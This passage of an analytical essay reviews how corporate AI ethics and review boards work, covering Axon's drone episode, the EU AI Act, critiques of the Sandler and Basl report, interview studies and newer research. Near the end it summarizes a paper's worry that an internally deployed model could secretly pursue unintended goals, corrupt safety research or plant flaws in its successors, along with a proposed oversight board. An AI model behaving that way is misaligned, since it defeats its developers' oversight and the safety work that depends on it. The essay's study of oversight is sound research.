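In spring 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers. The pilot would have allowed the drones only where they might keep an officer from using a gun. On 2 June, days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan. It would install such drones in schools and other public places and link them to constant AI surveillance. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it.

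Nine members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that the company had now bypassed its commitment to consult them. Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at eleven, which was correct in 2019, but the 8–4 vote means it had at least twelve members by 2022, and Fortune (2022) gives twelve.

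Axon's board had spent a year considering Taser drones, but for a different use with different risks. Axon could still argue that it had kept its promise, since the board had discussed the drones and the company had not launched one. A company should therefore have to consult its committee about each use of a product, and a major change of use should require a new review. The same rule would stop a bank from getting a model approved for small loans and then using it for mortgages without another review.

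Axon halted the drone program as the members left, PBS reported, so their resignations stopped it after their vote had failed to. But by April 2023 Axon was again describing weaponized robots as something to explore, and that July it bought a Belgian company that makes military drones. An Axon executive vice president led its new advisory council, which considered a limited number of products a year. Advisory board members can put great pressure on a company by resigning together, but only once, and the company then chooses their successors.

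### The case for advice

Advice can still be useful despite these failures. An advisory committee can start work quickly, because the company does not first have to settle who can overrule whom. It also costs little. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two meetings, so an eleven-member board cost at most $165,000 in fees, plus travel and some money for staff. An advisory committee may also learn more than one with a veto, because developers have less reason to hide a problem from someone who cannot stop their project. The Axon AI Ethics Board reported in 2019 that the company had always given it the information it asked for.

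IndiaAI's *Responsible AI Governance Framework* describes a similar tradeoff. An advisory committee leaves existing power structures alone but can become a "talking shop", while a committee with governing powers ensures enforcement but can become a barrier to adopting AI. The framework recommends the governing type for organizations with low-risk AI. Sandler and Basl would instead reserve strong powers for sensitive projects, which makes more sense. Higher stakes make a mistaken approval far more harmful but don't much change the harm a mistaken veto does to the company.

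A committee's veto also has limits. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can bind itself by contract to follow an external board, but it risks only a legal penalty if it breaks the contract. They think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal committee's decisions legally binding. A bank's internal committee can therefore stop a loan model only as long as senior managers respect its veto.

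A committee can have more influence without having a veto. The Axon board asked the company to respond publicly to the board's first report. A bank could go further and require a named executive to answer each Ethical Issues Profile in writing before launch. The executive could still reject the advice but would have to give reasons and take responsibility. This would be a sensible minimum for a lending system, where much of the harm from a mistake falls on refused applicants.

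### What European law now decides

Sandler and Basl left purview and standards to organizations because few laws then settled them, but the European Union's AI Act now settles some of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. These bans are hard constraints, so a committee in Europe has nothing to weigh in the cases they cover.

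The Act also classifies some uses as high-risk, including credit scoring for loans, software that sorts job applications, and remote biometric identification. These uses overlap with Sandler and Basl's list of sensitive work, but the Act classifies systems mainly by use, so a project is not high-risk just because it holds children's or genetic data.

Most of the Act's other rules began to apply in August 2026, but the high-risk rules have not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as lending will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Providers of high-risk systems will then need a plan for monitoring them after release, as the law firm Steptoe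 points out, whereas Sandler and Basl treat monitoring as optional. Until then, a European bank has to set many of its own standards for a loan model. The Act does not require it to have an ethics committee.

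## How later work used the report, and what review boards do in practice

Later writers treated *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* as a practical guide, and several made it sound more definite than it is. The first was Steven Tiell, Accenture's contact for the report. In *Create an Ethics Committee to Keep Your AI Initiative in Check* (Harvard Business Review, November 2019), Tiell told executives that the report "can serve as a manual". It is a manual only loosely, because Sandler and Basl do not recommend any particular form of committee. Tiell himself summarizes the report as a list of questions, beginning with what success looks like.

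Tiell was also more confident about committees than Sandler and Basl. He called robust governance that involves many stakeholders "the best chance organizations have" to identify and manage the risks. He mentioned Salesforce's ethics committee as an example but gave no results from it. He thought a lighter approach, in which teams add a few checks to their normal work, had limited strategic value. His most useful suggestion was to let people whom an AI system had failed complain to the committee, the responsible engineers or a regulator. A committee would learn from these complaints about harms it missed before launch.

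### From options to a recommended structure

*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) draws a fuller structure from the report and from work by Darrell West. In this structure, a company adopts a code of ethics and then sets up two bodies. An advisory group at the top brings in outside views, and a committee led by a chief data or AI officer guides policy and evaluates projects. The company also audits its products, assesses risks, trains staff and compensates or otherwise helps people it harms.

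Sandler and Basl include most of these elements among their eight ways to build ethical capacity, but they treat them as options that an organization can combine as it likes, whereas de Laat presents them as a package.

The difference matters because de Laat used the package to assess 24 AI companies that had committed themselves to ethical principles. He searched the web for what they had done. Fourteen had announced no concrete governance measures, two had only made their teams more diverse, and eight had set up an advisory group, a committee or both. Only SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind had both. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook had no outside advisory group, which de Laat took as a sign that they were unwilling to give outsiders influence. But a company with one committee has made an acceptable choice by Sandler and Basl's standards, especially if some members come from outside.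 Accenture was one of the 24 companies but not one of the eight with a governance body, although it may have had one it didn't publicize.

De Laat's results also give little reason to prefer two bodies to one. The companies that impressed him most, Google, Microsoft and IBM, had produced extensive training materials and free software for checking fairness and explaining decisions, but none of them had the full structure. SAP seems to have kept both of its bodies. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for responsible innovation, cites a 2023 source that describes them working together.

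Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made much less use of the report in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*. They searched 205 academic and 69 other sources for reusable solutions to problems in responsible AI, and first posted the catalogue in 2022. Its entry on ethics committees mentions the Accenture report in one sentence, alongside examples from Adobe and Sony. Lu and colleagues say that a committee approves and monitors projects, which hardly fits the purely advisory committees that Sandler and Basl describe. They also warn that a committee may lack the expertise to review a particular case. Sandler and Basl would presumably advise such a committee to consult outside experts.

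Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) then used the catalogue to support a stronger claim. Their summary of nine earlier reviews, *Toward Effective AI Governance*, reports that the literature describes AI governance committees as an effective practice, citing the catalogue and a related collection of accountability metrics. But the catalogue's entry on committees contains only a description, some examples and a drawback, with no data on whether committees work. Ribeiro and colleagues say the field needs more empirical validation.

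### The critique by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier

The most detailed criticism of the report is in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier call the report the most important work for their purposes, but think it "lacks both breadth and depth". They object that it covers only a handful of design considerations, in little detail, and does not focus on leading AI companies or on reducing risk. By risk they mainly mean threats to the lives and safety of large numbers of people. They are less interested in a company's reputation, which is one of Sandler and Basl's five standards of judgment.

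Several of Schuett and colleagues' additions concern what a board needs to stay independent of the company that created it, including funding. A company that pays for its board directly can use the money as leverage, so they prefer an arrangement like that of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years of funding in advance to a trust, and the board has a budget of $20 million a year.

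The company also has to decide how much time members will give and what to pay them. They could spend an hour or two a week on the board or work for it full-time. Members who give occasional advice might need only their expenses covered, but full-time members need salaries. A part-time board may be unable to examine a company's risk management properly.

A board also needs reliable information. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold information, delay it or hide it in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. They advise boards to build relationships with trusted employees and check important facts against several sources.

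Finally, if a review board can make binding decisions, the company needs to decide who can override them. One option is to let the company's directors do so only with at least the same proportion of votes. If six of nine review board members voted to stop a product, eight of twelve directors would have to vote to overrule them.

The complaint about breadth is partly unfair. Sandler and Basl discuss a committee's purview, its place in the organization, voting, dissent, deadlines and confidentiality, which is more than a handful of considerations. They also suggest three ways to audit a committee, whereas Schuett and colleagues admit they did not address how anyone would oversee the board. The complaint about depth is stronger. For example, Sandler and Basl say an organization needs clear rules for removing members but do not propose any. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority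 and a specific reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and would not let a company remove members because of their decisions.

Sandler and Basl could reply that they were writing for different readers. Accenture wanted to help companies in many industries start asking the relevant questions, and most hospitals and banks do not need advice on releasing the world's most powerful AI models. This is a good answer to the complaint about leading AI companies but a weaker one on funding and pay, because a small bank also has to decide early who pays its committee. Schuett and colleagues still end up close to Sandler and Basl's position, since they say that most choices depend on the context and that no single design suits every company.

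### Eight boards in practice

Neither guide is based on a systematic study of how such boards work. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* provides some evidence on this. For the paper, Emily Hadley, Alan Blatecky and Megan Comfort, of the nonprofit research institute RTI International, contacted 35 people who worked with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. They cite Tiell's article as one of several earlier works that proposed or described review boards.

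Eight of the 17 interviewees said that their organization had a review board. Seven of the others thought that one would be promising, and one thought that their organization was too small. The eight boards varied a great deal:

| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects, according to risk | No power to decide | Not specified |
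| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and issues caught before deployment |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | The co-chairs decide | Registered tools, reviews and their outcomes |
| Health | Projects in development, on request | No power to decide | Not specified |
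| Finance | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Five boards, all in health or finance, could decide whether a project went ahead, but their members had very different amounts of power. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, whereas if the co-chairs decide, the other members only advise.

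The boards drew on several kinds of expertise, including privacy, law, statistics and clinical work. None of the eight descriptions mentions a patient, a customer or an ordinary member of the public, although the government board included people from nonprofits. Sandler and Basl treated citizen members as optional, and most of these organizations seem to have done without them. According to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, the AI board for radiology at a large UK teaching hospital instead works with a separate group that represents patients and the public.

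Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers. Two had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to finish reviews on time because members put their main jobs first. Some boards with 12 or more members gave each review to three or four people. One interviewee in finance said a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health said a tool used with electronic health records could take more than a year to approve.

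The interviews also allow a rough comparison between boards and other ways to build ethical capacity. Four organizations gave one person the power to approve algorithms. This made decisions faster and responsibility clearer, but interviewees worried about overwork, conflicts of interest, narrow knowledge and what would happen when that person left. They saw a committee as the better choice. Written policies were more common than boards. Thirteen of the 17 organizations had them, including every organization with a board. Only two organizations, both in finance, used impact assessments or external audits.

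Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards appeared to be the most actively used and impactful approach. Their evidence does not really support this, since policies were more common and nobody had measured the impact of either.

No interviewee thought an institutional review board (IRB) was enough to govern AI, and six named at least one limitation. They said IRBs cover only research, often exempt data projects, have a reputation for slowing work down, follow a North American model that is not used everywhere, and are not designed to monitor a system for years after launch. One health organization required an IRB review separate from its AI review. These objections concern using an actual IRB for AI, so they don't rule out Sandler and Basl's plan to borrow some features of IRBs.

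### Money and existing procedures

Thirteen of the 17 interviewees named financial tension as a challenge. Seven said people saw AI governance as losing money because it slowed development, and three said their organizations put rapid deployment ahead of ethics. But two interviewees, from finance and health, said their organizations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive, because their reputations depended on the well-being of customers and patients.

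Ten interviewees named integration with existing governance as a condition for success, making it the most common answer. Six named support from leaders. In finance, for example, a review board fitted easily into the procedures banks already used to manage the risks of their models. Sandler and Basl took committees in research and medicine as their main starting point, but this finding suggests that a bank may do better to add ethicists and members of the public to a model risk committee that already has staff, authority and a place in the approval process. Such a committee might still think mainly about risks to the bank.

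### The missing measure of success

The interviewees struggled to answer the first question on Tiell's list, "What does success look like?", and none felt fully confident in a measure. Four of them tracked figures such as the number of reviews, approvals or registered tools, but nobody could say what number would count as success.

These figures are hard to interpret. If a board catches 20 problems one year and 5 the next, it may have become careless, or the developers may have learned to avoid the problems. A lack of public failures may be due to good judgment or luck. The difficulty of measuring a board's value also makes the board vulnerable when money is short. One interviewee said that people who worked on responsible AI were often among the first to lose their jobs, because they scored poorly on measures of code or efficiency.

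Hadley and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, two conferences, social media and referrals, so the figure of eight of 17 can't be used to estimate how common boards are. They also chose to interview technical staff rather than leaders, and those at large organizations may not have known about reviews in other departments. The study is most useful for showing how much boards can differ.

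### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Organizations have changed since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies often describe individual employees who raised ethical concerns on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 describe more specialized jobs and routine procedures for testing fairness, explaining models and documenting them. A committee starting work today can therefore probably expect more useful documents from developers than one that started in 2019.

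However, a few of the studies examined regulated fields such as finance and health care, and their findings are less encouraging than those from the 2023 interviews. Organizations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. If the tests are poor, a board can learn little from them even when it reviews every model.

A small company may not need a board. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a startup with about ten people in development and related roles that used a workshop to plan for the European Union's AI Act. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, and his coauthor extracted 14 requirements from the law. The developers then compared these with their current work, suggested ways to meet them and chose priorities. This resembles the lighter approach that Tiell thought had limited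 value, but it gave the developers a say in how to meet the requirements. A company might still want an outside check, because the developers favored requirements that helped users or themselves and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking.

The largest AI companies raise a different problem because they use powerful models internally before releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that internal use of the most advanced models could be more dangerous than past public releases. They worry most that a company will use a model for AI research while the model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could corrupt safety research or plant flaws in its successors.

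Under an April 2025 proposal, AI companies would create two bodies. A team of employees would test each model before internal use and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company could use the model, who could have access and for what purposes. The board could also review daily use of the model, audit users' access and ask for outside tests. Its members would be independent experts or, if the model raised national security concerns, government officials.

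This board would have much more power than most of the committees that Sandler and Basl describe, and it would keep that power after approving a model. But it would depend on the company's employees for much of its evidence, and the company would appoint the independent experts. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an external board can fail if others can overrule or disband it. They also wrote that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. That was too strong even then, since they note that OpenAI's safety framework already covered some agents that only its own staff used.

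By the end of 2025, few AI companies had promised strong oversight by a board risk committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written commitments of 12 companies. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on this measure, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. OpenAI's directors could reverse a decision by its managers, a power that an internal ethics committee usually lacks. But the scores cover only written commitments, and directors who have never reversed a decision may be reluctant to reverse one about a major product.

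None of these newer studies measures what a committee changes. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed ran controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Interviews can show how people experience a review but not what they would have done without it.

A committee may also influence projects before it reviews them. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) reports interviews with six German officials, only one of whom described an AI-specific body with formal authority. Some officials said that teams narrowed their projects before involving units for data protection, cybersecurity or accessibility, which could have veto power. If teams do the same before an AI committee sees their work, the committee's records won't include the ideas they dropped, whether harmful or good.

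A company could learn more by using the test cases that Sandler and Basl suggested for audits. If an auditor submitted 20 proposals with known flaws and the committee caught the flaws in 14, the company would know that the committee had caught 70% of them, but not whether managers would have acted on its advice. To measure the effect on real projects, a company with more low-risk proposals than its committee could read might randomly choose which ones got a full review. It could then compare errors and complaints in the two groups a year after launch.
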